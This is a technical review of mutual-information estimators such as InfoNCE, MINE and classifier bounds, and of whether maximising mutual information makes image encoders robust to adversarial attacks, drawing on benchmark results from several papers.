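If the labels are equally likely, H(Y) is log M. Qin, Kim and Gedeon (2021), in *Neural Network Classifier as Mutual Information Evaluator*, use this connection to treat classifiers as estimators of mutual information. If a ten-way classifier has a cross-entropy of 0.2 nats on fresh data, the images carry at least 2.10 nats of information about their labels. If the classifier is a linear probe, the same lower bound applies to the representation. As with InfoNCE, a high cross-entropy does not show that the information is missing.

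This bound can't exceed log M, but neither can the mutual information, since an image can't carry more information about a label than the label's entropy. The ceiling therefore never holds the bound below the true value, whereas the InfoNCE ceiling comes from the design of the task and may be far below it. The two bounds can differ even when their ceilings are the same. In the eight-symbol example, an eight-way classifier makes no errors and gives the full 2.08 nats. InfoNCE with eight candidates gives only 1.56, because negatives can duplicate the positive, whereas a classifier's denominator includes each label exactly once.

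When some labels are more common than others, log M is larger than H(Y), and using it can push the estimate above the true mutual information. Qin and colleagues tested this with five overlapping Gaussian clusters, each containing between 7% and 33% of the data. In one dimension, the mutual information was 1.02 nats, but the ordinary softmax estimate was 1.11. The entropy of these labels is 1.49 nats and log 5 is 1.61, so using log 5 would add 0.12 nats, enough to explain the excess of 0.09. Their corrected softmax, which weights each term in the denominator by the frequency of its label, gave 0.96. It also raised average accuracy per class from 84.6% to 87.7% on an unbalanced set of bird photographs.

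The supervised contrastive loss treats all examples with the same label as positives for one another. *Generalizing Supervised Contrastive learning* (2025) finds that, without an extra adjustment term, this loss may not give a valid lower bound on the mutual information between representation and label.

### The sample-size theorem

Since the InfoNCE ceiling comes from K, one might hope to escape it with more candidates or a better bound. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that this hope is limited by the amount of data. Suppose a procedure takes n samples and outputs a number that, for every possible distribution, is at or below the true mutual information with probability at least 0.99. Then for any particular distribution and any n of at least 50, the number is at most

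$$2\log n + 5$$

with probability at least 0.96. The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 could therefore support a guarantee of about 27 nats at most. A guarantee of 100 nats would take more than 10²⁰ samples.

The idea is clearest in the companion result for the divergence D(P‖Q), where the procedure knows P exactly and sees n samples from Q. Let Q̃ be a mixture that draws from Q with probability 1 − 1/n and from P with probability 1/n. Every outcome is at least 1/n times as likely under Q̃ as under P, so D(P‖Q̃) is at most log n. But with probability at least 1/4, a set of n samples from Q̃ contains no draws from P, and it is then distributed exactly like a set from Q. So a procedure that often reported a lower bound above log n for Q would also do so too often for Q̃, where the bound would be false.

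The result for mutual information uses the birthday paradox. If n samples contain no repeats, we can't tell from them whether there are infinitely many possible values or only somewhat more than n². In the second case the entropy is only a little over 2 log n, and mutual information can't exceed entropy.

InfoNCE with all n samples as candidates has a ceiling of log n, and no method with the same guarantee can reach much more than twice that. The limitation is therefore mostly not specific to InfoNCE, but it does depend on the guarantee holding for every distribution. Someone who knows that the data are Gaussian, or that there are only ten equally likely labels, can do better.

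McAllester and Stratos propose an estimator that gives up the guarantee. It estimates H(X) and H(X|Y) separately, using the cross-entropy of a trained model for each, and subtracts the second from the first. Each cross-entropy is an upper bound on its entropy, so the difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mutual information, but it can reach large values with a feasible amount of data. The classification bound keeps its guarantee because H(Y) is known and only H(Y|X) needs a model. Ryu and colleagues note that the theorem also doesn't apply to plug-in estimates, including the one from InfoNCE-anchor, since they don't rely on a lower bound for the final estimate.

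### Bias and variance

Some rival estimators have no ceiling at log K, but they are unstable when the mutual information is high. The inequality of Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, which Poole and colleagues used to prove the InfoNCE bound, can equal the mutual information exactly. Evaluating it requires averaging the density ratio r over independent pairs. The true average is 1, but most of it comes from rare pairs with very large ratios. In the eight-symbol example, r is 8 for one independent pair in eight and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 7.

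Song and Ermon proved that with the best critic and n independent pairs, the variance of this estimator is at least

$$\frac{e^{I(X;Y)}-1}{n}.$$

When the mutual information I is 10 nats and n = 256, the estimate's standard deviation is over 9 nats, almost as large as I. For large n, the same lower bound on variance applies to MINE, which trains a network f to maximise E[f] over true pairs minus log E[e^f] over independent ones. Keeping the variance constant requires a batch that grows like e^I, and K must grow at the same rate to keep the InfoNCE ceiling above I. When K is too small, InfoNCE instead gives stable estimates that are too low, which makes it the better choice for proving that information is present.

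Song and Ermon's estimator, SMILE, clips extreme ratios before averaging them. This reduces the variance, but the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound, because clipping large ratios can push it above the true mutual information.

They also checked whether estimators behave consistently on images. Independent variables should give an estimate of zero, processing the data shouldn't increase the estimate, and two independent copies of a pair should give twice as much as one. No estimator they tried passed all three tests. Those based on density ratios, which include InfoNCE, failed the doubling test when the mutual information was high. The ceiling alone would cause this. If one pair has 5 nats of mutual information, two copies have 10, but an InfoNCE estimate with 256 candidates can't exceed 5.55. The difference between two InfoNCE values can therefore be much smaller than the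 true difference, even when their order is right.

### How many negatives help

The best K for training can be well below the K that gives the tightest bound. In recommendation systems, for instance, the positive is an article the user clicked and the negatives are articles the user saw and ignored. Some of the ignored articles would have suited the user just as well. Adding more negatives makes it more likely that at least one deserves a higher score than the positive, and the loss then wrongly trains the model to score it lower.

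Wu and colleagues trained models with different numbers of negatives on three tasks. As they added more negatives, performance rose and then fell. The best number was 4 for news recommendation, about 20 for film recommendation and 180 for matching headlines to articles, where the labels were the most reliable. The corresponding ceilings are 1.6, 3.0 and 5.2 nats.

The researchers also built a model that weighs sets of candidates likely to correct the critic against those likely to mislead it. Its predicted optima agreed with the experiments, but the researchers chose its main weight after seeing which value worked, so the agreement is weaker evidence for the model. The news task also doesn't satisfy the conditions of the bound, because its negatives come from the same page view as the positive and so are not independent of the user.

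### Two uses from 2026

The log K ceiling still affects recent work. Tai (2026), in *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free*, derives a limit on how capable and robust a robot-control model can be at the same time, and checks several estimators on Gaussian data with known mutual information. In one series of tests, the true value grew with the number of dimensions. At 256 dimensions, InfoNCE was off by 92% and MINE by 93%, and a method based on nearest neighbours gave no usable result above 64 dimensions. Because InfoNCE cannot exceed log K, an error of at least 92% is unavoidable when the mutual information is 12.5 times log K. Tai reports that the theoretical limit held in every test, but underestimating capability and robustness makes such a limit easier to satisfy, so these tests were unlikely to reveal a violation.

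Tai also used InfoNCE to measure how much information the image encoder of OpenVLA, a robot-control model, shares between clean images and the same images after a PGD attack with a budget of 8/255. The result was 4.6 nats, close to the ceiling of 4.85 for batches of 128. A separate upper bound, based on a Gaussian approximation, was 87 nats. If the critic didn't just memorise its pairs (there were only 200), the lower bound shows that some information survives the attack, but not whether the encoder preserves 5 nats or 80.

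In *Leakage-Aware Encrypted Semantic Communication with Key-Conditioned Signal Perturbation*, Kaaki, Slim and colleagues (2026) train a transmitter to hide messages from an eavesdropper by reducing the InfoNCE value between the original representation and the one the eavesdropper receives. Their batches of 512 give a ceiling of 6.24 nats, and the measured values were only about 0.3 to 0.8, so saturation isn't a concern. But secrecy requires an upper bound on leaked information, and InfoNCE is a lower bound. They acknowledge that their constraint "does not bound the true MI" and treat the value as a proxy for relative comparisons. Even those are uncertain, because they trained a separate critic for each version of the system.

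In this system, training increases the weight of the leakage penalty whenever log K − L exceeds a target of 0.5 nats. Without log K, the value would never be positive, so the weight could only fall. The eavesdropper's attempts to reconstruct the text are better evidence of secrecy. On a channel with little noise, adding the InfoNCE penalty reduced the eavesdropper's score from 0.233 to 0.071 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers did not test an eavesdropper retrained against the finished system, which might recover more of the text.

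## Does maximising the bound make an encoder robust by itself?

The InfoNCE loss includes no term for adversarial perturbations, so any robustness would be a side effect. Mutual information doesn't depend on how far a representation moves when the input changes, so there is little mathematical reason to expect this side effect. In experiments on encoders trained without adversarial perturbations, attacks that change each colour value by at most one level out of 255 bring accuracy close to zero.

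### Stretching a representation

Reversible processing, such as the encryption in the earlier example, leaves mutual information unchanged. It also leaves the best achievable InfoNCE bound unchanged, because that bound depends only on K and the density ratio r. A smooth invertible map multiplies p(x,y) and p(x)p(y) by the same factor, so r stays the same for every pair.

Suppose an input has two coordinates and the encoder multiplies the first by 1000, so that z = (1000x₁, x₂). Dividing by 1000 recovers the input, so the encoder loses no information. But a perturbation of 0.01 in x₁ shifts the representation by 10. Let x₂ be −1 for cats and +1 for dogs, and suppose a classifier gives each input the label of the stored example whose representation is nearest. The stored examples are a cat at (0, −1) and a dog at (0.01, 1). An attacker moves a cat from (0, −1) to (0.01, −1). Before encoding,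 the moved input is 200 times closer to the stored cat than to the stored dog. After encoding, it is 10 away from the cat and only 2 away from the dog, so the classifier labels it a dog.

A linear probe could avoid this error by giving the first coordinate no weight. The example therefore shows that the value of the mutual information doesn't determine whether an encoder is robust or fragile, and that robustness depends partly on the classifier that uses the representation.

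Real encoders also stretch their inputs unevenly. Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Is Local Enough?*, measured seven trained image encoders: three supervised, two self-supervised (trained without labels) and two trained on images with text. They used the gradient at each image to predict how far a small perturbation would move the representation. The predicted movement was about 130 to 220 times larger in the most sensitive direction than in a random one. These predictions hold only for very small changes. In the most sensitive direction, the actual movement differed from the prediction by more than 10% for at least 90% of images before the perturbation reached a tenth of a colour level, and the representation then moved less than predicted. The supervised encoders had the same unevenness, so contrastive training isn't its only cause.

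### Encoders without randomness

An ordinary encoder is deterministic, so it always gives the same vector for the same image. With continuous inputs, I(X;g(X)) is then typically infinite, even if the encoder discards almost everything. For example, an encoder might output only the average brightness of an image. Each further decimal place of that number adds about 2.3 nats of information about the image, and the decimal places continue indefinitely, so I(X;g(X)) is infinite, as it is for an encoder that keeps every pixel.

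For a dataset of n distinct images, the mutual information is finite but no more useful. If each image is equally likely, it is log n for any encoder that gives every image a different vector. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, this is 10.8 nats, and a network with random weights would almost certainly reach it. Giving two of the images the same vector would lower it by only 0.00003 nats. Robust and fragile encoders can therefore both reach the maximum.

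Comparing two views of an image, such as its top and bottom halves, avoids infinite mutual information because neither half determines the other. All invertible encoders still give the same mutual information, since each preserves everything the halves share. If the bound rises while the encoders remain invertible, neither the mutual information nor the gap due to finite K has changed, so the critic's error must have fallen. Training has put the same information into a form that a limited critic can use.

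Whether this discourages stretching depends on the critic. A bilinear critic, zᵀWz′ with a learned matrix W, can absorb any invertible linear map, including multiplication by 1000, so stretching need not increase the loss. SimCLR compares only the directions of two vectors, which do change when a coordinate is stretched. But it is trained only on random crops and colour changes, which are a poor substitute for changes chosen by an attacker. For a linear function of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image, with Gaussian random weights, an attacker who chooses the sign of each change can move the output about 44 times as far as random signs typically do.

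### Experiments with invertible encoders and tighter bounds

Tschannen and colleagues tested how closely a representation's usefulness follows mutual information. They split images of handwritten digits into top and bottom halves, encoded each half separately, and trained the encoders to raise the InfoNCE bound between the two vectors. They then trained a linear probe to identify the digit from the representation of the top half. A linear classifier on the raw pixels of that half was about 85% accurate.

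The first experiment used encoders that were invertible by design, so the true mutual information could not change during training. The bound and the probe's accuracy both rose. The researchers then trained an encoder of the same design to make linear classification as hard as possible. This encoder also had the maximum mutual information, but a new probe did worse on its output than on raw pixels.

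The second experiment used encoders that could become non-invertible but started close to the identity map. The researchers added the same random noise to both halves, so the noise became part of the information they shared, and an encoder that discarded it would lose mutual information. Training still made the encoder harder to invert while raising the bound and the accuracy. The researchers measured invertibility by the condition number, the ratio between the encoder's largest and smallest local stretching factors (1000 in the two-coordinate example). The rising ratio shows that maximising the bound didn't keep the stretching even, but it doesn't necessarily mean the encoder became less robust. The ratio could have risen because the encoder shrank some directions, and an encoder that shrinks noise may resist some perturbations.

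Tighter bounds did not give better representations. Using a small neural network as the critic gave a tighter bound than using a bilinear critic, but the resulting encoder barely beat raw pixels, while the bilinear critic gave the best accuracy. The researchers measured the difference in tightness with the estimator of Nguyen and colleagues, because the InfoNCE values were all too close to their ceiling to show it. In a final experiment, they trained convolutional and fully connected encoders to the same value of the bound. The convolutional encoders, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, gave clearly higher accuracy, although the two kinds did equally well with supervised training.

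Ryu and colleagues similarly found on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, that estimating mutual information more accurately did not improve linear-probe accuracy. They trained encoders with several losses under identical settings. InfoNCE-anchor, their more accurate estimator, reached 65.74%, against 65.98% for ordinary InfoNCE. The single-candidate version reached only 61.69%, despite its accurate estimates on Gaussian data.

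Both groups measured accuracy on unchanged images, so their results don't directly concern robustness. But the results weaken the argument that maximising mutual information should produce robustness, because the size of the bound doesn't reliably predict even that accuracy.

### Eight encoders under attack

*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) tests seven publicly available self-supervised encoders for robustness and compares them with a supervised one. All eight use ResNet-50, a standard convolutional design, and were trained on ImageNet. Of the seven, only SimCLR and MoCo v3 use InfoNCE. BYOL and DINO train one copy of a network to match the output of another, SwAV assigns images to clusters, and Barlow Twins and VICReg reduce the correlation between coordinates of the representation.

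The researchers froze each encoder and put a linear classifier on top. They ran 18 attacks that compute a new perturbation for every image and 16 that use one universal perturbation for many images. They then repeated the tests on nine other image datasets, with a new linear classifier for each. The table gives accuracy in percent, with PGD running for 40 steps.

| Encoder | Contrastive? | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, average of all attacks | ImageNet, PGD at 0.25 levels | ImageNet, PGD at 1 level | Other datasets, average of all attacks |
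|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | Yes | 74.6 | 40.5 | 42.6 | 0.8 | 40.3 |
| SimCLR | Yes | 68.9 | 32.1 | 26.8 | 0.2 | 33.0 |
| BYOL | No | 74.6 | 38.9 | 39.8 | 0.5 | 36.6 |
| VICReg | No | 71.3 | 37.0 | 42.6 | 1.2 | 37.7 |
| Barlow Twins | No | 71.2 | 36.5 | 42.6 | 1.2 | 37.8 |
| DINO | No | 75.3 | 34.2 | 25.9 | 0.1 | 35.6 |
| SwAV | No | 75.3 | 32.6 | 26.7 | 0.1 | 32.4 |
| Supervised | No | 76.1 | 34.5 | 35.4 | 0.3 | 31.2 |

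Çağatan and colleagues conclude that self-supervised encoders are generally more robust than the supervised one. Their results on datasets other than ImageNet support this, at least on average. But on ImageNet, SimCLR, DINO and SwAV had lower average accuracy under attack than the supervised encoder. SimCLR looks slightly better only when the drop is measured relative to clean accuracy: 53%, compared with 55% for the supervised encoder.

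The averages are also a poor measure of robustness, because a real attacker would use whichever attack works best. One attack changes a single pixel and leaves every encoder with at least 66% accuracy, while another reduces all eight to zero. PGD with a budget of one colour level, an eighth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget, reduces every encoder to about 1% or less.

The results are even more extreme on CIFAR-10. In *Supplementary Material for Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy list clean accuracies between 91.0% and 94.7%, but no encoder exceeded 0.03% under PGD with a budget of one level.

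A one-step attack made the same encoders look much better. When its budget rose from 0.25 to 1 colour level, the accuracy of all seven self-supervised encoders on CIFAR-10 went up (from 33% to 53% for MoCo v3), while the supervised encoder's accuracy fell from 43% to 30%. Since a larger budget can't make a model safer, the attack probably overshot, which would fit Szymkowiak and colleagues' finding that gradient-based predictions fail well below one colour level. These failed attacks still count in the self-supervised encoders' favour in the averages.

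PGD at 0.25 levels was also weaker than it could have been. Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility*, seem to have tested the same SimCLR encoder, since the two papers' one-step results agree to within 0.1 percentage points. (The agreement also shows that the 2025 paper, which gives its budgets as plain numbers, measures them in colour levels.) At 0.25 levels, their PGD attack left SimCLR with 10.9% accuracy instead of 26.8%, and AutoAttack left it with 4.4%. The supervised encoder kept 16.2% under AutoAttack. Neither paper reports AutoAttack results for MoCo v3, VICReg or Barlow Twins on a ResNet-50, so their lead at this budget is uncertain.

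The advantage of self-supervised encoders shrank when Çağatan and colleagues fine-tuned them, retraining each encoder together with its classifier. It also mostly disappeared in segmentation, where a model labels every pixel. With frozen encoders, all eight models lost between 73% and 78% of their clean score on one segmentation benchmark.

The two contrastive encoders differ so much that InfoNCE alone can't explain how robust an encoder is. All three versions of MoCo use InfoNCE, but their average accuracy under attack on ImageNet rose from 17.4% for v1 to 32.4% for v2 and 40.5% for v3. The second version added a small nonlinear network after the encoder during training and used stronger image alterations. The third added another small network and used larger batches. Because several things changed at once, we can't tell which of them helped. Architecture also matters. Replacing the ResNet-50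 with a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, raised MoCo v3's relative drop from 46% to 61% but lowered DINO's from 55% to 46%.

### The false-negative explanation

Gupta and colleagues argue that contrastive training without labels makes encoders more vulnerable than supervised training does, contrary to a 2019 idea that self-supervised features are more robust. They attribute this to false negatives, negatives that belong to the same class as the positive. In a batch of 256 CIFAR-10 images, each image has about 25 false negatives. Contrastive training pushes all these images apart, so the representations spread evenly over a sphere instead of forming tight clusters. The classes then lie close together, and a small perturbation should be enough to move an image across a class boundary.

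To test this, the researchers trained ResNet-50 encoders on CIFAR-10 for 1,000 epochs each, using nearly the same image augmentations for every method, and averaged the results over five runs. With supervised contrastive learning, which has no false negatives, representations of images from different classes were on average 1.98 times as far apart as those of images from the same class. For contrastive learning without labels, the ratio was 1.19. Under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 1/255, accuracy was 24.3% with supervised contrastive learning, 18.6% with ordinary supervised training and 13.7% with contrastive learning without labels.

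They also tried removing the suspected cause by dropping any negative whose representation is too similar to that of the image in question, using a threshold that becomes stricter as training proceeds. Accuracy under the same attack rose from 13.7% to 19.3%, closing a little over half of the gap to supervised contrastive learning. This is the best evidence for the explanation, because the encoder and the rest of the training stayed the same.

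The method also moves the loss further from a valid bound on mutual information, as removing matching negatives did in the eight-symbol example. So the encoder became more robust when the researchers violated a condition of the bound.

The theory is weakest at its last step, which infers from classes being close together that small perturbations are enough for an attack. Distances between classes are measured in the representation space, but the attacker's budget limits changes to the image. Well-separated clusters offer little protection if the encoder turns a tiny change in the image into a large change in the representation. Gupta and colleagues say the inference follows intuitively from the definition of adversarial examples, but they don't bound how much the encoder can amplify a change in the image.

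Çağatan and colleagues raise two empirical objections. They measured distances within and between classes for their own encoders on CIFAR-10 and found no meaningful correlation with robustness. They also point to exceptions among the ResNet-50 encoders. MoCo v3 was the most robust on average even though it uses negatives. DINO, which uses none, had the largest relative drop (64%) under the per-image attacks.

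Gupta and colleagues had found the opposite order for these two methods. Under AutoAttack at 0.25 levels, DINO kept 51.5% accuracy and MoCo v3 kept 27.9%. But they tested both as vision transformers, which suit DINO but not MoCo v3, so the two sets of measurements are compatible. False negatives probably explain part of the difference between encoders that are otherwise trained alike, but they don't explain the ranking of different methods.

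The dispute concerns very small perturbations. At the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, Gupta and colleagues found that both supervised and self-supervised encoders had 0.0% accuracy under PGD and AutoAttack. Two adversarial contrastive methods, which use perturbations in training, reached 40.8% and 39.8% under AutoAttack. Removing false negatives from these methods added 2.3 and 1.5 percentage points.

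## What does worst-case mutual information say about robustness?

Ordinary mutual information is measured on clean inputs, which may be partly why maximising it offers so little protection. Zhu and colleagues considered the information that remains after an attacker alters the inputs. They proved that if this quantity is small enough, no classifier built on the encoder can be robust, and they trained encoders to keep it large. The theorem is sound, but applying it to a real encoder requires an upper bound on the information, and their estimator is built on a lower bound.

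### Representation vulnerability

The attacker in this theory alters a whole distribution of inputs. Let X be a randomly drawn clean image and X′ the image after the attack. The distribution of X′ can be anything in an ∞-Wasserstein ball of radius ε around the distribution of X. A Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another, and the ∞ version counts only the longest move. The ball therefore contains the distributions an attacker can produce by moving each input by at most ε, the usual limit on adversarial perturbations.

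Worst-case mutual information, written I_ε(g) here, is the smallest value the attacker can force. Representation vulnerability is the amount the attacker can remove:

$$I_\varepsilon(g) = \inf_{X'} I(X';g(X')), \qquad \mathrm{RV}_\varepsilon(g) = I(X;g(X)) - I_\varepsilon(g).$$

Vulnerability is never negative, because the attacker can always leave the inputs alone. Its definition needs no labels, and multiplying the representation by a constant doesn't change the vulnerability. Zhu and colleagues contrast this with an earlier definition based on how far the output moves, under which dividing an encoder's output by a large number makes the encoder look more robust.

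The drawback of this invariance is that the definition ignores how far a perturbation moves the representation. It pairs each perturbed image with its own representation, g(x′), and never compares g(x′) with g(x). The encoder from the previous section that stretches one coordinate by a factor of 1000 has the same worst-case information as an encoder that leaves its input unchanged. Another problem is that when ordinary mutual information is infinite, as it typically is for deterministic encoders, the vulnerability is infinite or undefined even if I_ε(g) is finite.

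### Two classes and a one-bit encoder

Zhu and colleagues first study a case that avoids this problem because the encoder has only two possible outputs. The label Y is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the input is Gaussian with mean Yθ, so the two classes are mirror images. The encoder outputs the sign of a weighted sum of the input's coordinates. On clean inputs both signs are equally common, so the mutual information is the entropy of a fair coin, log 2. An attacker reduces it by pushing every input in the same direction, which makes one sign more common than the other.

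Let AG be the adversarial gap, the increase in error rate under attack for the best classifier that uses this sign. Let H₂(t) be the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability t. For gaps of up to one half, the theorem is

$$\log 2 - H_2\!\big(\tfrac12-\tfrac12\mathrm{AG}\big) \;\le\; \mathrm{RV}_\varepsilon(g) \;\le\; \log 2 - H_2\!\big(\tfrac12-\mathrm{AG}\big).$$

The paper prints the two bounds in the wrong order, which would make the lower bound larger than the upper one. In the correct order, the left bound guarantees a small gap when vulnerability is low, and the right bound rules out a small gap when vulnerability is high.

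An encoder can satisfy this guarantee and still become useless for classification under attack. Suppose the weighted sum has mean −1 or +1 and standard deviation 1, and the attacker can shift it by 1. Clean accuracy is 84%. If the attacker pushes each class towards the other, accuracy falls to 50%, the same as guessing. The accuracy gap is 0.34, so the vulnerability must lie between 0.06 and 0.26 nats, and its actual value is 0.12. The encoder therefore keeps at least 0.57 of its original 0.69 nats under any attack within the budget, including the one that reduces accuracy to 50%.

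This is possible because the attack that minimises information is different from the one that minimises accuracy. Pushing the classes in opposite directions leaves the two signs equally common, so the output still carries log 2 nats about the perturbed input, but none about the label. Smaller gaps correspond to even smaller changes in information. A gap of ten percentage points requires a vulnerability of only 0.005 to 0.020 nats, which would be hard to measure.

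### A limit on every classifier

The general theorem covers any encoder and any number M of equally likely labels. It relies on Fano's inequality, which limits how well anyone can guess Y from evidence that carries little information about it. Let Ŷ be the guess and p the probability that it is wrong. Someone who has seen Ŷ can learn Y in two steps. They first find out whether the guess was wrong, which takes at most log 2 nats. If it was, they find out which of the other M − 1 labels is correct, which takes at most log(M−1). The remaining uncertainty H(Y|Ŷ) is therefore at most log 2 + p log M. It also equals log M − I(Y;Ŷ), and rearranging gives

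$$p \ge 1-\frac{I(Y;\hat Y)+\log 2}{\log M}.$$

The paper's appendix first states this with a minus sign before log 2, which would rule out even a perfect guess, but the proof uses the correct sign.

Next, let the guess be h(g(X′)), the output of a classifier h that sees only the representation of the perturbed image. The representation depends on the label only through X′, so by the data processing inequality I(Y;Ŷ) is at most I(X′;g(X′)). This remains true if the attacker knows the label. Finally, the attacker can choose the X′ that makes this information as small as possible. The adversarial risk is the probability that some allowed perturbation of a random input causes an error, so it is at least the error rate under that particular choice. For every classifier h,

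$$\mathrm{AdvRisk}_\varepsilon(h\circ g) \ge 1-\frac{I_\varepsilon(g)+\log 2}{\log M}.$$

Robust accuracy is therefore at most (I_ε(g) + log 2)/log M. With ten labels and I_ε(g) = 1.08 nats, this limit is (1.08 + 0.693)/2.303, or 77.0%. With no information, the limit is 30%, although a classifier can then reach only 10%.

The slack comes from rounding up twice in Fano's inequality. Learning whether the guess was wrong takes only H₂(p) nats, which is less than log 2 unless p is one half, and log(M−1) is less than log M. Keeping the exact terms gives a sharper condition,

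$$H_2(p)+p\log(M-1) \ge \log M - I_\varepsilon(g),$$

which one can solve numerically for the smallest possible p. The table compares the two limits on robust accuracy for ten labels.

| Worst-case information (nats) | Limit from the theorem | Limit from the sharper condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.1% | 10.0% |
| 0.50 | 51.8% | 49.5% |
| 1.08 | 77.0% | 71.5% |
| 1.39 | 90.3% | 80.7% |
| 1.61 | 100% | 86.5% |

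When worst-case mutual information is above 1.61 nats, the theorem places no limit on a ten-way classifier's accuracy. With two labels, as in the Gaussian example, it never places a limit, because the bound is always at least log 2/log 2, or 100%.

The theorem shows that worst-case information is necessary for robustness. An encoder that supports 90% robust accuracy, about the level that Bartoldson and colleagues estimated for people, must keep at least 1.38 nats of information under every attack, or 1.76 by the sharper condition. But no amount of information is sufficient, because none of it has to be about the label. The second step of the proof removes that requirement by replacing information about the label with information about the whole image.

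### Estimating the worst case

To estimate I_ε(g), Zhu and colleagues used MINE, the mutual information neural estimator that Belghazi and colleagues published in 2018. It is based on the Donsker-Varadhan bound. For any bounded critic T,

$$I(X;Z) \ge \mathbb{E}_{p(x,z)}[T(x,z)] - \log \mathbb{E}_{p(x)p(z)}\big[e^{T(x,z)}\big].$$

McAllester and Stratos give a short proof of the bound. Let P be the distribution of true pairs and Q that of independent pairs. Multiplying Q by e^T, where T is the critic, and rescaling the result to sum to 1 gives a distribution R, which is the estimate of P implied by the critic. The right-hand side of the bound equals D(P‖Q) − D(P‖R). Since D(P‖Q) is the mutual information and D(P‖R) can't be negative, the bound follows. It is exact when T is the logarithm of the density ratio P/Q, plus any constant.

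The Donsker-Varadhan bound is closely related to InfoNCE. Both reward high scores for true pairs and penalise high scores for independent ones. Unlike InfoNCE, the Donsker-Varadhan bound averages over independent pairs only, so it has no log K ceiling. For any given critic, it is also at least as tight as the inequality of Nguyen and colleagues used to prove the InfoNCE bound, because that inequality follows from this bound by log t ≤ t − 1.

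But MINE is unstable, as described earlier, because rare pairs with very high scores can dominate the average. McAllester and Stratos found an error in the theorem meant to show that MINE needs only a moderate number of samples.

Their experiments suggest how much MINE can underestimate mutual information. They used Gaussian data with a known mutual information of 18.41 nats, drew batches of 128, and tuned each estimator to come as close to the true value as possible. MINE gave 9.38 nats, and InfoNCE gave 4.82, just under its ceiling of 4.85. When the true value was 4.13 nats, below that ceiling, MINE still gave only 2.57.

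Worst-case information requires a search over perturbations as well as a critic. Zhu and colleagues alternate between the two:

1. They take a batch of images and use PGD to move each one, within the budget, so as to lower the current critic's estimate. Moving an image also changes its representation.
2. They adjust the critic by one gradient step to raise the estimate on the perturbed batch.
3. After many rounds, they keep the critic that achieved the highest estimate, repeat the PGD search on test images with this critic frozen, and average the results.

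The CIFAR-10 experiments used batches of 128, a perturbation budget of 8/255 and seven PGD steps of about 2.5/255 each. The critic mapped the image and its representation to vectors and took their dot product. The search only moved the sampled images individually, so it covered a small part of the Wasserstein ball around the true distribution.

### Vulnerability and accuracy on CIFAR-10

The researchers measured vulnerability in several image classifiers, including VGG, ResNet and DenseNet, using each classifier's ten logits as the representation. Some classifiers were trained normally, and others were trained adversarially with a budget of 2/255 or 8/255. Networks with lower estimated vulnerability tended to have a smaller gap between clean and robust accuracy. This agrees with the Gaussian theorem, but it is weak evidence that information is what matters. Adversarial training makes a network's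 outputs harder to change, which would reduce both vulnerability and the accuracy gap regardless of how they are related. The predicted label is also read directly from the logits, so an attack that scrambles them will usually change the label too.

Zhu and colleagues then compared the theorem's limit with measured robust accuracy. For ordinary networks, the estimated worst-case information and the robust accuracy were close to zero, while the limit was about 30%. For adversarially trained networks, robust accuracy was around 50% and the limit about 75%. They call this "reasonably tight". The highest estimate of worst-case information was 1.08 nats, for an adversarially trained DenseNet121. They concluded that even this network's representation was not robust enough for a classifier to exceed 77% robust accuracy.

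Adversarially trained networks also differed from ordinary ones in their early layers. The researchers individually measured the 128 neurons in the second layer of a small network, and those in the adversarially trained version were less vulnerable. They point out that a layer can't carry more information than its neurons do in total, if the neurons are independent given the image. If every neuron loses its information, so does the layer. However, if each of the 128 neurons keeps just 0.013 nats, the sum exceeds 1.61 nats, and the theorem then no longer limits a ten-way classifier.

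### Training on the worst case

Zhu and colleagues also used the estimate as a training objective. They maximise ordinary information minus β times the vulnerability, and with β = 1 the ordinary term cancels:

$$\max_g \min_{X'} I(X';g(X')).$$

This has the same min-max structure as adversarial training, but needs no labels. The encoder was the front part of a small convolutional network and output 64 numbers. For comparison, a second encoder of the same design was trained to maximise ordinary mutual information, following a 2018 method by Hjelm and colleagues. A small neural network was then trained with labels on top of each encoder, using either ordinary or adversarial training. The table gives accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10, averaged over four runs. Robust accuracy is measured under PGD attacks with a budget of 8/255.

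| Encoder | Training of the classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary information | Ordinary | 58.8 | 0.2 |
| Ordinary information | Adversarial | 29.8 | 15.1 |
| Worst-case information | Ordinary | 62.5 | 14.1 |
| Worst-case information | Adversarial | 52.3 | 31.5 |
| Supervised throughout | Ordinary | 86.3 | 0.1 |
| Supervised throughout | Adversarial | 70.7 | 40.5 |

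With an adversarially trained classifier, the worst-case encoder reached 31.5% robust accuracy, compared with 15.1% for the ordinary encoder, and its clean accuracy was also much higher. Adversarially training only the classifier could not make up for a fragile encoder, and it halved the ordinary encoder's clean accuracy. The worst-case encoder also did slightly better on clean images when neither classifier was adversarially trained. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the information it keeps generalises better. It had no such advantage on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where its clean accuracy was 96.7% and the ordinary encoder's was 97.0%.

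Stopping the classifier's training early raised the worst-case encoder's robust accuracy from 14.1% to 27.5% without adversarial training of the classifier. Clean accuracy fell to 51.6%. The researchers chose the stopping point by its robust accuracy, so the 27.5% figure is somewhat optimistic.

Robust accuracy also improved on three other datasets, but the comparison is sometimes not very informative. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, adversarially trained classifiers reached 40.2% with the worst-case encoder and 19.6% with the ordinary one. The ordinary encoder's classifier had exactly the same accuracy on clean and perturbed images, with no variation between runs. It had probably learned to give every image the same label, so perturbing an image could not change its answer. On MNIST the worst-case encoder reached 60.6%, compared with 16.7% for the ordinary encoder, but full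 supervision reached 95.7%.

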